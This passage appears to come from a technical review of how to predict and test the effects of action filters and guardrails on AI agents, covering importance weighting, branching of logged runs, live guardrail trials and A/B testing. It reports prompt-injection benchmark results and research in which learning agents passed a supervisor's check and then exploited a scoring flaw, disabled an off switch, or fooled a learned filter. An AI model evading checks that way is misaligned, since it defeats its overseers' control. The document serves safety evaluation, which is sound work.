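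Weighting still produces a number, so the problem is easy to miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 logged runs, a hard filter fires in 40, and 3 of the other 960 are harmful. Runs in which the filter never fires get a weight of 1 because they are equally likely with and without it, and runs in which it fires get a weight of 0 because they can't happen as logged when the filter is on. The weighted harm rate is therefore 0.3%, the lower end of the no-firing bound, which in effect treats every blocked run as harmless. Self-normalised weighting gives 3/960, or 0.31%, because it implicitly assumes that blocked runs are harmful as often as the rest.

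More unfiltered logs don't help, just as they don't for a fallback that the agent never used. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents, applies the overlap condition to a gate that decides whether an agent loads a "skill", a packaged set of instructions. The logs must include cases where the skill was loaded and cases where it wasn't, and the analyst must state which policy governs everything after the gate's decision. Unfiltered logs don't meet the first requirement for a filter, because they only show what happens when actions aren't blocked.

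An operator can add a refusal to a logged transcript and sample the agent's next proposal, but this doesn't show what would happen if the agent carried the proposal out, so at some point the operator has to run the agent.

### How far a run drifts after a change

*The Replay Gap* used coding agents to test the assumption behind replay, that a change leaves the rest of the run as it was. The study was about routers, which pick a cheap or an expensive model for each step, so the change it tested was a switch to a different model partway through the run.

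Two agents, one using the small model Qwen3-4B and the other the larger Qwen3-14B, had up to 50 steps to fix each real software bug from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The study comprised about 900 rollouts. For each task, one model first completed a run. The run was then restarted from the points 30% and 70% of the way through by re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh container and restoring the recorded conversation. Only one of the 11,702 re-executed commands returned a different exit code. From each point, both models continued the run separately. The original model's continuation is a control, because it differs from the recorded run through noise alone.

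The table shows replay validity, the share of the recorded run's remaining steps that still matched before the first difference.

| Switch | Fork point | Still valid after the switch | Still valid in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large model | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small model | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small model | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

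About three quarters of the early switches led to a different command at the first step, compared with 35% of early controls for the small model and 6% for the large model.

The controls drifted too, even though both models were set to choose their most probable output. More than 90% of the small model's controls departed from the recorded run at some point, probably because of how the serving software batches and rounds its calculations. This kind of drift doesn't bias a prediction of average harm, because if nothing has changed, a second run is another sample of the same behaviour and the recorded run is an equally good guide to the average. Drift causes errors when a change also makes some outcomes more likely.

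There is some evidence that the switches did this. None of the 359 controls changed whether the agent solved its task, but five of the switched runs did. The study also tested a simple log-based forecast, which predicted the result of a switch from the second model's own logged run on the same task. The forecast was right 97–100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases either the forecast or the real outcome was a success, and the forecast was wrong in all five. It missed three successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Predicting failure every time would have been right in two of the five. (Only the three missed successes are also among the five changed outcomes.)

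There is little evidence about outcomes. The agents solved only 0–3% of the tasks without a switch of models, and the five changed outcomes came from three tasks. The study used one agent framework and two models from one family, with 30 tasks in each comparison, and it didn't test filters. The same model continues after a block, so a run would probably drift less than after a switch, but nobody has measured this in the same way. Late changes had less effect than early ones because much of the work was already done, and this probably applies to filters too. A filter that fires mainly when an agent tries to publish finished code should be easier to predict than one that fires in the first few steps.

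### Guardrails tested live

Researchers who study guardrails, which are monitors that judge an agent's actions, have often run the guarded agent instead of predicting its behaviour. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *SafeMCP*. They recorded unguarded agents on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. For guardrails that can only stop a run, they checked which recorded runs each guardrail would have stopped. They tested two other guardrails live because these change what happens next instead of only cutting the run short. One makes the agent generate a new action after a rejection, and the other, SafeMCP itself, removes risky tools from the list that the agent receives.

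Replaying a stopping rule on logged runs requires knowing when the harm occurred. Wang and colleagues' safety score for ToolEmu counts an unsafe run as prevented if the guardrail flagged it, even if the flag came after the damage.

Removing tools can change how an agent chooses among those that remain, because the list of tools is part of its input. Removal can therefore differ from simple masking, whose effects can often be predicted from unfiltered logs. In a live test on tasks that tempt agents to acquire unnecessary privileges, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.35 for usefulness with SafeMCP and 0.17 without it. Replaying a stopping rule on unfiltered logs could never predict such a gain, because ending a run early can't complete a task that the agent had failed.

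*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping an agent's run with giving the agent feedback, using the same monitoring model for both. One system ended the run when the monitor detected a problem. The other gave the agent the monitor's analysis before the action ran and let it reconsider. The table shows the results for a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB).

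| Response to a detected problem | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: user tasks completed | ASB: attacks that succeeded | ASB: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 56.2% | 26.9% | 82.3% | 12.5% |
| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Give feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 6.8% | 18.9% |

An operator who planned to give the agent feedback, but replayed the monitor as a stopping rule, would have predicted the attack rate fairly accurately. They would have greatly underestimated task completion, predicting around 21% on AgentDojo when the live rate was 43%. The comparison is imperfect because the stopping system also included a separate filter on the agent's inputs.

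The content of the feedback also mattered. In another test, Mou and colleagues sent an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B either the monitor's full analysis or only its safety rating. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time with the full analysis and 26% with the rating alone, compared with 86.5% without a monitor. The monitor was the same in both versions, so the acceptance rule f(s,a) is not enough to predict how an agent will behave behind a filter that sends messages. An operator who changes the message after a test would need to evaluate the filter again.

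Live tests also show that a good offline score can be a poor predictor of live performance. In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their best guardrail correctly classified 79.9% of 324 individual actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. They then let this guardrail block actions live on 45 tasks. After a block, the agent received a short explanation and could try again up to twice before the run ended.

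Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the other two runs ended because the guardrail blocked too many actions. Of those two, one had been safe without the guardrail and one unsafe. One other run changed from unsafe to safe. Ordinary variation between runs could explain three changes in 45. The effect was small partly because these tasks were harder to judge, and the guardrail was only 50% accurate on actions taken from them.

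A net improvement can also hide a large loss of useful work. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) extracted 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving, then gave the relevant rules to an agent as extra instructions. This is not an action filter, because it doesn't intercept actions, but the trial reports side effects in unusual detail. The agent attempted each of 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task included one step designed to provoke bad behaviour. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

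Three reviewers then judged what the rules had done in each of the 300 runs that used them.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules made 129 runs safer and reduced the legitimate work completed in 55. The number of runs that finished all their legitimate work fell by only 21, from 147 to 126, so the averages understate how often the rules interfered with legitimate work. The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements.

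Results from one agent don't transfer reliably to another. *RAIL Guard* (2026) compared guardrail strategies in 6,400 runs of four models. Overall, checking the agent's text worked about as well as checking its actions before they ran, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the unsafe rate was 2.4% with the text check and 6.8% with the action check. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that guardrails that forecast an action's consequences could protect agents, but the benefit varied between models and environments and sometimes came with fewer completed tasks.

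### Continuing runs from the first firing

An operator can get the accuracy of a live trial without rerunning everything. Until a filter first fires, the filtered agent behaves exactly like the unfiltered one, so the beginning of each logged run is also a genuine beginning of a filtered run. Runs in which the filter never fires need no further work. For each of the others, the operator restores the run at the first firing, lets the filter respond as it would in deployment, and continues live to the end with the filter on. The estimate is then

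harm rate with the filter = (harmful runs with no firing + harmful continued runs) / N

where N is the number of logged runs. A continued run counts as harmful if the damage occurred either before or after the firing.

In the 1,000-run example, only 40 runs need continuing. If one continuation is harmful, the estimated harm rate is (3 + 1)/1,000, or 0.4%, down from 1.2%. With the no-firing bound alone, the rate could be anywhere between 0.3% and 4.3%.

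The same continuations also measure usefulness. In the log, 700 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, including 25 of the 40 that the filter affects. If 3 of the 15 affected failures become successes in the continuations and 10 of the 25 affected successes become failures, the success rate with the filter is 693/1,000, or 69.3%.

This calculation uses no importance weights, so its error doesn't grow with the number of filtered steps. It also doesn't require the agent's action probabilities, and it works for all four filter designs. If the filter fires again during a continuation, it does so in the live run.

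For a soft filter, the operator can draw a random number at each logged action to decide whether the filter fires there. A less noisy option is to use the probabilities directly. The chance that the first firing comes at step t is

f₀ · f₁ · … · fₜ₋₁ · (1 − fₜ)

The operator continues the run from each step where the filter could first reject an action, and weights the result by the probability that the first rejection happens there. For each logged run, these weights and the chance F that the run passes untouched add up to 1, so the weights can't grow large as importance weights can. Suppose each of the 40 runs contains one suspicious action that the filter accepts 20% of the time. The untouched part contributes 0.48%, as calculated earlier. One harmful continuation has a weight of 0.8 and adds 0.8/1,000, or 0.08%, for a total of 0.56%.

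### Sampling error and cost

With a hard filter, joining each logged beginning to its live continuation gives one complete run of the filtered agent, so the 1,000 logs and 40 continuations are as informative as 1,000 live runs with the filter on. An estimate of 0.4% has a standard error of 0.20 percentage points and a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%.

The comparison with the unfiltered agent is more precise than two separate trials would be, because 960 of the runs are identical with and without the filter. The 0.8-point fall has a standard error of about 0.3 points, whereas two independent sets of 1,000 runs would give 0.4.

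Repeating the continuations helps only a little. If every affected run had the same 2.5% chance of a harmful continuation, continuing each one ten times would lower the standard error only from 0.20 to 0.18 points. Most of the uncertainty is about harm in runs that the filter never touches, and new continuations can't reduce that uncertainty. Collecting more logs would help more. With 10,000 logged runs, the filter would fire in about 400, and continuing a random 40 of these would lower the standard error to about 0.11 points without adding live work.

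Even if all 40 continuations are harmless, that result is consistent with a harm rate of up to 7.2% among affected runs, which would add 0.29 percentage points to the overall rate. The operator therefore shouldn't conclude that the filter makes those runs safe.

This saves more computation when the filter fires rarely. The earlier filter fires in 63% of 100-step runs, so the operator would have to continue 630 runs out of 1,000, or a random sample of those 630. To compare several filters, the operator needs separate continuations for each one but can reuse the same logged beginnings.

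### What branching requires

The operator must be able to restore the conversation, files, running programs and any counts the filter keeps, such as the number of earlier blocks, as they were when the filter fired. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents on long tasks, includes a template for branching a run from a saved state. The template records the branch point, a snapshot of the environment, the preserved history and the intervention, which can be a block. It also records whether the branch's outcome was executed, validated or only estimated, and only executed branches provide the evidence this method needs.

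Restoring the agent's environment is practical in a container but often impossible in production, where the agent may have sent an email or used a website that has since changed. The agent may also respond to a block by asking the user for permission, but the original user is no longer there to answer, and a simulated user may be more or less willing to agree than the original. Continuing the run can also cause real damage unless it happens in a sandbox.

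Some runs will fail to restore, and dropping them can bias the estimate. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept a restored run only if it matched the original step by step, which is a sensible check. But if runs that use outside services are harder to restore and more dangerous, dropping them makes the filter look safer than it is. The operator should report how many affected runs were lost and count them as harmful when calculating an upper limit on harm.

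The model, its settings and its instructions must also be the same as in the logs. The operator can test this by continuing some runs from the same points with the filter off. In the example, 9 of 40 affected runs were harmful in the log, so unfiltered continuations should be harmful about as often. If they aren't, either restoring the runs altered something important or the model has changed.

### Evidence from other branching studies

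Experimenters have already used branching to study interventions other than filters. To find a rule for when to intervene, Zhang and colleagues restored agents partway through simulated household tasks and recorded what happened if the agent continued, gave up, or handed the task to an expert. A rule based on the predicted chance of failure did badly, because many runs with a high chance of failure could no longer be saved. Among runs with a predicted risk above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%.

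They then trained a controller on branches that handed the task to a stronger model, and tested it live on 300 new tasks. It handed off the task 35% of the time and the agents succeeded on 45% of tasks, compared with 48% and 37% for the rule based on failure risk. The lesson from the branches therefore also applied in live use, although the test compared two controllers and didn't check a predicted success rate.

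A single continuation can be misleading about an individual run. Zhang and colleagues repeated branches five times from 72 points in each of two environments, and the best choice changed at 4.2% of the points in one environment and 8.3% in the other. This matters less for a filter's average harm rate, because noise in individual continuations tends to cancel out.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) ran 128,340 branches from 1,562 simulated runs of robot arms. In one setting, 66 runs failed, and only 14 of them included a point from which the robot had at least an estimated 50% chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery movement was also available. In other settings, the same movement made success less likely. A prediction about a filter therefore has to include the exact response that follows a rejection.

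Their results also show that branching is unnecessary when an alarm ends the attempt and starts the task again. The new attempt is like any other run in the log, so ordinary logs are enough to calculate whether stopping is worthwhile. For these robots, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs.

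A small set of branches can be enough to reject a bad filter. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) used a pilot to estimate how often an intervention rescued a failing run and how often it disrupted a successful one. The full-scale test confirmed the pilot's predictions of when interventions would help. Interventions consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, because those agents had more successes to disrupt than failures to rescue. For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time, rescuing 30% of its failures gains 3 percentage points, but disrupting 10% of its successes loses 9.

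### The missing test of weighted predictions

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses importance weights to predict how a language-model agent will behave behind a filter and then runs the filtered agent to check. Zhao and colleagues compared a prediction with a live gate, as described earlier, but in their prediction each refusal ended the run. Liu and colleagues checked a learned simulator against real runs, but without filters. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* applied importance weights to logs from a deployed system. It evaluated one turn at a time, capped the weights at 50, and did not claim to estimate long-run results without bias.

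*The Replay Gap* leaves weighted estimators to future work and predicts that long runs and the huge variety of possible texts would cause problems for them. Both problems are much milder for a filter that silently resamples and rarely fires, so such a filter is the best candidate for a first test. About 2,000 live runs would be enough to measure a success rate near 70% to within 2 percentage points and expose a seriously wrong prediction.

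### Agents that keep learning

Training the agent further with the filter in place can change its proposals, which would invalidate both the weights and the continuations. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the direction of the change depends on the learning algorithm.

Langlois and Everitt studied four algorithms. Q-learning values each action as if the agent could take the best action at every later step. Virtual Sarsa instead uses the next action the agent chooses, before filtering, and Empirical Sarsa uses the one that actually runs. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and keep those that earn the most reward. They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best without a filter, as long as every action continues to occur in every state. A strict filter breaks that condition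 because it stops some actions from ever running.

In the main experiment, an agent chose to do a task either in a simulation or in reality. It could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. In reality, honest work earned 2 points and exploiting the flaw earned 3. In the simulation, honest work earned 0 and exploiting the flaw earned 1. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

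| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | Behaviour in the simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw |

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. The first two algorithms ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies produced a policy that passed the check and then exploited the flaw in reality. In a second environment, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch that would have interrupted them, while the first two algorithms left it alone.

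Further Q-learning behind a filter should therefore not change the proposals of an agent that has already learned the best unfiltered policy, so its old logs will remain useful. If an agent learns to work around the filter, its old logs will go out of date. Langlois and Everitt didn't test policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, so their results don't show which case applies to a particular coding agent. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

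An agent can also adapt without any training. A language model can read earlier refusals in the same run and change its approach, and live continuations capture this. But they don't capture the effect of notes that an agent saves about blocked commands and reads at the start of its next task. Its later runs would depart from the logs at the first step, before the filter has fired. To capture this, the operator would have to restore and continue a whole sequence of tasks.

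After an update, the operator can sample new proposals in a set of logged states and compare them with the old ones. A clear difference means the old logs no longer describe the agent. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they still do, because the change may be in states that the logs rarely contain. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, the policy that fooled the supervisor differed from the best unfiltered policy only in the simulation, and an agent that preferred reality entered the simulation 10% of the time.

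## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that run recommender systems routinely try out changes in A/B tests, which randomly assign users or requests to the old or new version and compare the results. An analyst can also use a finished A/B test to check off-policy evaluation, by predicting the new version's results from the old version's logs and comparing the prediction with the actual results.

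### Thirty-nine past A/B tests

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, did this for 39 A/B tests of a commercial product recommender. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations and used an outcome based on clicks.

Each action was a ranked list of products, and there were so many possible lists that some importance weights were enormous. Without a cap on the weights, the confidence intervals were so wide that the estimates would never have favoured either system. To detect a 1% change in one test, Gilotte and colleagues needed a cap below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but one above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias. They chose 100 and compared four ways of handling the behaviour that the cap removes.

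| Treatment of the removed behaviour | Correlation with the live result | Real improvements missed | Predicted improvements confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | −0.15 | 64% | 28% |
| Assume it performs like the rest (self-normalising) | 0.24 | 33% | 47% |
| Self-normalise within groups of similar situations | 0.36 | 28% | 53% |
| Normalise within each situation | 0.49 | 16% | 56% |

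The margin of error on the correlation was 0.35 for the first method and 0.13 for the last. Even the best method was wrong about nearly half the improvements it predicted.

The last two methods did better because they avoid an error that ordinary self-normalising can introduce. In Gilotte and colleagues' example, a tenth of customers are registered and produce an average reward of 10, while the rest produce 1. A new system raises the registered customers' average to 12, which lifts the overall average from 1.9 to 2.1. The cap removes 30% of the new system's behaviour towards registered customers and none towards the others. The estimate then gives registered customers too little weight and comes to 1.8, so the new system wrongly appears worse than the old one, which averaged 1.9.

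The same thing could happen with a filter. If the largest weights fall on tasks that involve production servers, and harm is most common in those tasks, capping the weights and then normalising them over all tasks makes the filter look safer than it is. Normalising separately for each kind of task would reduce the error.

Gilotte and colleagues consider missing a real improvement much worse than accepting a false one, because a bad system that passes the offline stage wastes only the time spent on an A/B test. An operator of AI agents may consider accepting a false improvement worse, since a live test of a bad filter can end in deleted files.

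These 2018 results come from a much harder problem than evaluating a mild filter. In the earlier 50-step example, no run could have a weight above 64.7, so a cap of 100 would never apply. But harms, like clicks, are rare. Gilotte and colleagues put the typical click rate in display advertising at about one in a thousand and argue that a fitted model barely reduces the noise in such data.

### Coding assistants and health coaching

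*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares a coding assistant's scores in offline tests with the results of A/B tests with users. This is evidence about offline testing in general, because the offline scores are not importance-weighted estimates. Rejections in one offline test had rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.62 with users' dismissals of suggestions in two groups of experiments. The ratio of acceptances to rejections in the same test had correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 with dismissals, stronger in the first group but weaker in the second. For another pair of measures, the correlation changed sign between two phases of the work. The paper describes these results as associations among selected experiments, not as evidence that offline scores predict the results of future A/B tests.

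For language-model agents, the closest work to evaluating a filter on deployed logs is a 2025 pilot, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students used a web-based health coach that could search the web, run code and send email. The logs covered 23 sessions and 350 turns, 280 of which the students rated.

The researchers estimated the results of four rules for when the coach should use a tool. Two of them amount to hard resampling filters on the choice of tool. "Never use a tool" rejects every tool, and "always use a tool" rejects every turn without one. When the second rule required a tool, they drew its type from the coach's logged habits, which preserves overlap for the same reason that resampling does.

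The researchers had to reconstruct the coach's action probabilities. The calibration error was larger, at 0.157, for the choice of tool, which is what the four rules change.

On a combined score, always using a tool scored 0.304 and never using one scored 0.044, but the 95% intervals overlapped (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). On a score that left out the users' ratings, never using a tool did better, at 0.328 to 0.229. The estimates suggested that always using a tool would make things worse for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. This is a good reason to break down a filter's predicted effects by type of user, although there were only seven students across the four types.

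The researchers made no claim about long-run value and left live validation to future work, so nobody knows how accurate these estimates were.

### Using overlap to sharpen a live test

Off-policy evaluation can also reduce how often an A/B test picks the worse algorithm. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated tests of two similar recommendation algorithms. The ordinary A/B test picked the worse algorithm 27% of the time, while importance weighting, using just one algorithm's log, picked it 9% of the time. The weighted estimate of the new algorithm's performance was noisier, but the errors in the estimates for the two algorithms tended to move together, as in the paired estimates described earlier for comparing filters.

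Several recent methods bring this advantage into the A/B test itself. Suppose a share β of runs has the filter on and the rest do not. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, pool both groups and treat the runs as if a mixture of the two policies had produced them. For a filter, their estimator can be written as

estimated change = (1/N) Σ [(W − 1) / (βW + 1 − β)] · G

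where N is the number of runs in both groups together, G is a run's score and W is its usual importance weight. An ordinary A/B test with equal groups in effect multiplies the score of every filtered run by 2 and that of every unfiltered run by −2. The bracket always lies between those two values, so a huge W can't make the estimate explode. If a run is equally likely with and without the filter, W is 1 and the run gets no weight at all.

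With equal groups and single decisions, Konishi and colleagues derive the same formula differently, by comparing each algorithm with a hypothetical one halfway between the two.

Sakhi and colleagues simulated single decisions with ten possible actions and equal groups. The estimator's variance was 19 times smaller than that of an ordinary A/B test when the two policies were close, 2.8 times smaller when they were less similar, and 1.1 times smaller when they were very different. Konishi and colleagues tested the formula on records from a video app that included every user's reaction to every video. The formula required 100 to 200 samples to reduce the rate of wrong choices to 5%, compared with 350 to 400 for the ordinary test. All of these A/B tests were simulated, even those that used real data.

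The estimator needs accurate action probabilities. When Sakhi and colleagues added errors to the probabilities, the estimator was sometimes less accurate than the ordinary A/B estimate. In simulated recommendation sessions with learned probabilities, it did well in short sessions but failed in long ones. A more cautious version, which moves towards the ordinary estimate where the probabilities are doubtful, beat that estimate at every session length from 1 to 32 steps.

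### Counting only the runs where the filter fires

These methods work well for a filter that seldom fires, because most runs are the same with and without it. Jeunen explains that where two policies agree, outcomes add only noise to the comparison. The operator can use this without knowing any action probabilities by running the filter silently in the control group, where it records what it would have rejected but lets everything through.

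Runs in which the filter never fires are equally likely in both groups, so they can be excluded from the comparison. This leaves filtered runs in which the filter fired at least once and control runs in which it would have fired. The method works for all four filter designs, including those that send messages. For a soft filter, the control runs must also include the random draws that decide each rejection.

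The next table applies this to the earlier example in which a hard filter fires in 4% of runs. It assumes 1,000 runs in each group and the harm and success rates from the example with live continuations.

| Measure | True change | Standard error, ordinary A/B test | Standard error, affected runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | −0.8 points | 0.40 points | 0.31 points |
| Success rate | −0.7 points | 2.06 points | 0.65 points |

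The operator needs about a tenth as many runs to estimate the success rate with the same precision. The gain for the harm rate is much smaller because the filter fires in most of the runs that would have been harmful (9 of every 12 in the example), leaving few harms unrelated to the filter to remove.

The advantage shrinks as the filter fires more often. If two policies differ with probability ε at each step, they agree throughout a run of T steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. Sakhi and colleagues use this to show that their estimator reduces to the ordinary A/B test when rewards arrive only after many steps. If a filter has a 1% chance of firing at each of 100 steps, only 37% of runs have no firings and drop out of the comparison.

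Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, change which actions the system takes during the test. Their design samples an action more often if the two policies being compared disagree about it and its outcome is uncertain. In simulations, it needed 39–51% of the data that an even split needed for the same accuracy, even when that split already used overlap.

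Gupta and Maji's rule would be dangerous to use when testing a filter outside a sandbox, because the actions that best fit the description are the risky ones. In the earlier one-step example, where 10% of proposals are risky and the filter accepts a fifth of them, the rule would make the agent take risky actions on about 82% of decisions, raising the harm rate from 3.9% to about 25%.

In the same example, 10,000 unfiltered decisions with correct weights give an estimate of the filter's effect on the harm rate with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. If the filter is on for half of the decisions, the overlap estimator's standard error is 0.17 points, because the filtered agent takes fewer of the risky actions that provide most of the information. An operator who fully trusted the weights would therefore gain no precision from turning the filter on. A live test is useful because a direct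 comparison of filtered and unfiltered decisions remains valid when the weights are wrong.

### Testing a prediction in five steps

An operator can check a prediction about a new filter in stages, starting with those that need no new runs.

**The weights should average about one.** Operators should check this before capping or normalising, which would hide any discrepancy. In the earlier example, slightly overestimating the pass rate lowered the average by 39%. That would be easy to spot with 10,000 logged runs under the 50-step soft filter, where the average has a standard error of about 0.05. The check can also reveal behaviour missing from the logs. For example, the average will be about 0.96 for a hard filter that sends messages and fires in 4% of runs.

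However, the average can't show whether the operator has evaluated the right filter. For any acceptance rule f, the weights f/Z average one as long as Z is computed from the same f, even if the deployed filter uses a different threshold. The check also doesn't use outcomes, so it can't detect mislabelled harms or hidden causes that affect both the agent's choices and the outcomes.

Inspecting the largest weights can reveal calculation errors, because a resampling filter's rules set a maximum weight. A run weight of 200 under the 50-step filter, for example, must be a mistake. Large weights that are correct show which runs the estimate depends on, and the operator can read those runs. But an action that never appears in the log has no weight to inspect, and small weights don't show that the environment will respond as it did before.

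An operator who has already tried a mild filter can test the prediction method by predicting that filter's results using only logs from before it was switched on, then comparing the prediction with what happened. This tests the outcomes as well as the weights, so it can reveal hidden causes, mislabelled harms and unexpected reactions to a block. If the users, tasks or model changed at about the same time, though, the comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from errors in the method.

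Accurate predictions for a mild filter are also weak evidence that predictions for a strict one will be accurate. In the 50-step example, 10,000 logged runs are about as informative as 2,900 live runs if the filter accepts half of all risky proposals, but only about 370 if it accepts a fifth. The prediction should also be more accurate than assuming that the filter changed nothing. If the harm rate fell from 1.2% to 1.0%, even 10,000 filtered runs would measure the new rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish a correct prediction from the assumption of no change.

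Running the new filter silently, without letting it affect the agent, measures the share of runs in which it would fire at least once. The test uses current tasks and the software that the operator intends to deploy, so it can reveal a wrong threshold, a missing input or a change in the agent's work since the logs were recorded. If the filter fires in 4% of 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so the operator would notice that a prediction of 2% from the logs was too low.

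When a filter runs silently, only its first firing in each run reliably indicates what it would do in deployment. After that, the unfiltered agent carries on with an action the filter would have stopped, so later firings may never happen in deployment, and others may occur instead. Silent running also can't show how the agent responds to a block. Branched runs can provide some of that evidence before any user encounters the filter.

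Before starting a small randomised rollout, the operator should record the expected firing, success and harm rates, with their margins of error, and then compare them with the results. The control group should keep running the filter silently. The main comparison should be either the ordinary difference between the groups or the difference based on affected runs. The weighted overlap estimator is a poor choice because it would repeat any error in the weights that produced the prediction.

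A rollout can reveal large errors from any source, including those caused by reactions to a block that no log contained, but it will usually miss small errors in a harm rate. Suppose the operator predicts a harm rate of 0.4% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and the rollout includes 1,000 filtered runs. A true rate of 0.8% would probably go unnoticed. A short rollout also can't show how agents or attackers will adapt over several months. Where agents share a repository, the operator should randomise whole repositories instead of single runs to avoid the interference described earlier.

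If the rollout contradicts the prediction, the firing rates help locate the error. When first firings are as common as in the silent run but harm is higher than predicted, the likely cause is what the agent does after a block. When the rate of first firings differs from the control group's by more than chance would explain, the filter has changed the agent's behaviour before it fires. This could happen if the agent's instructions mention the filter, or if the agent has saved notes about earlier refusals.
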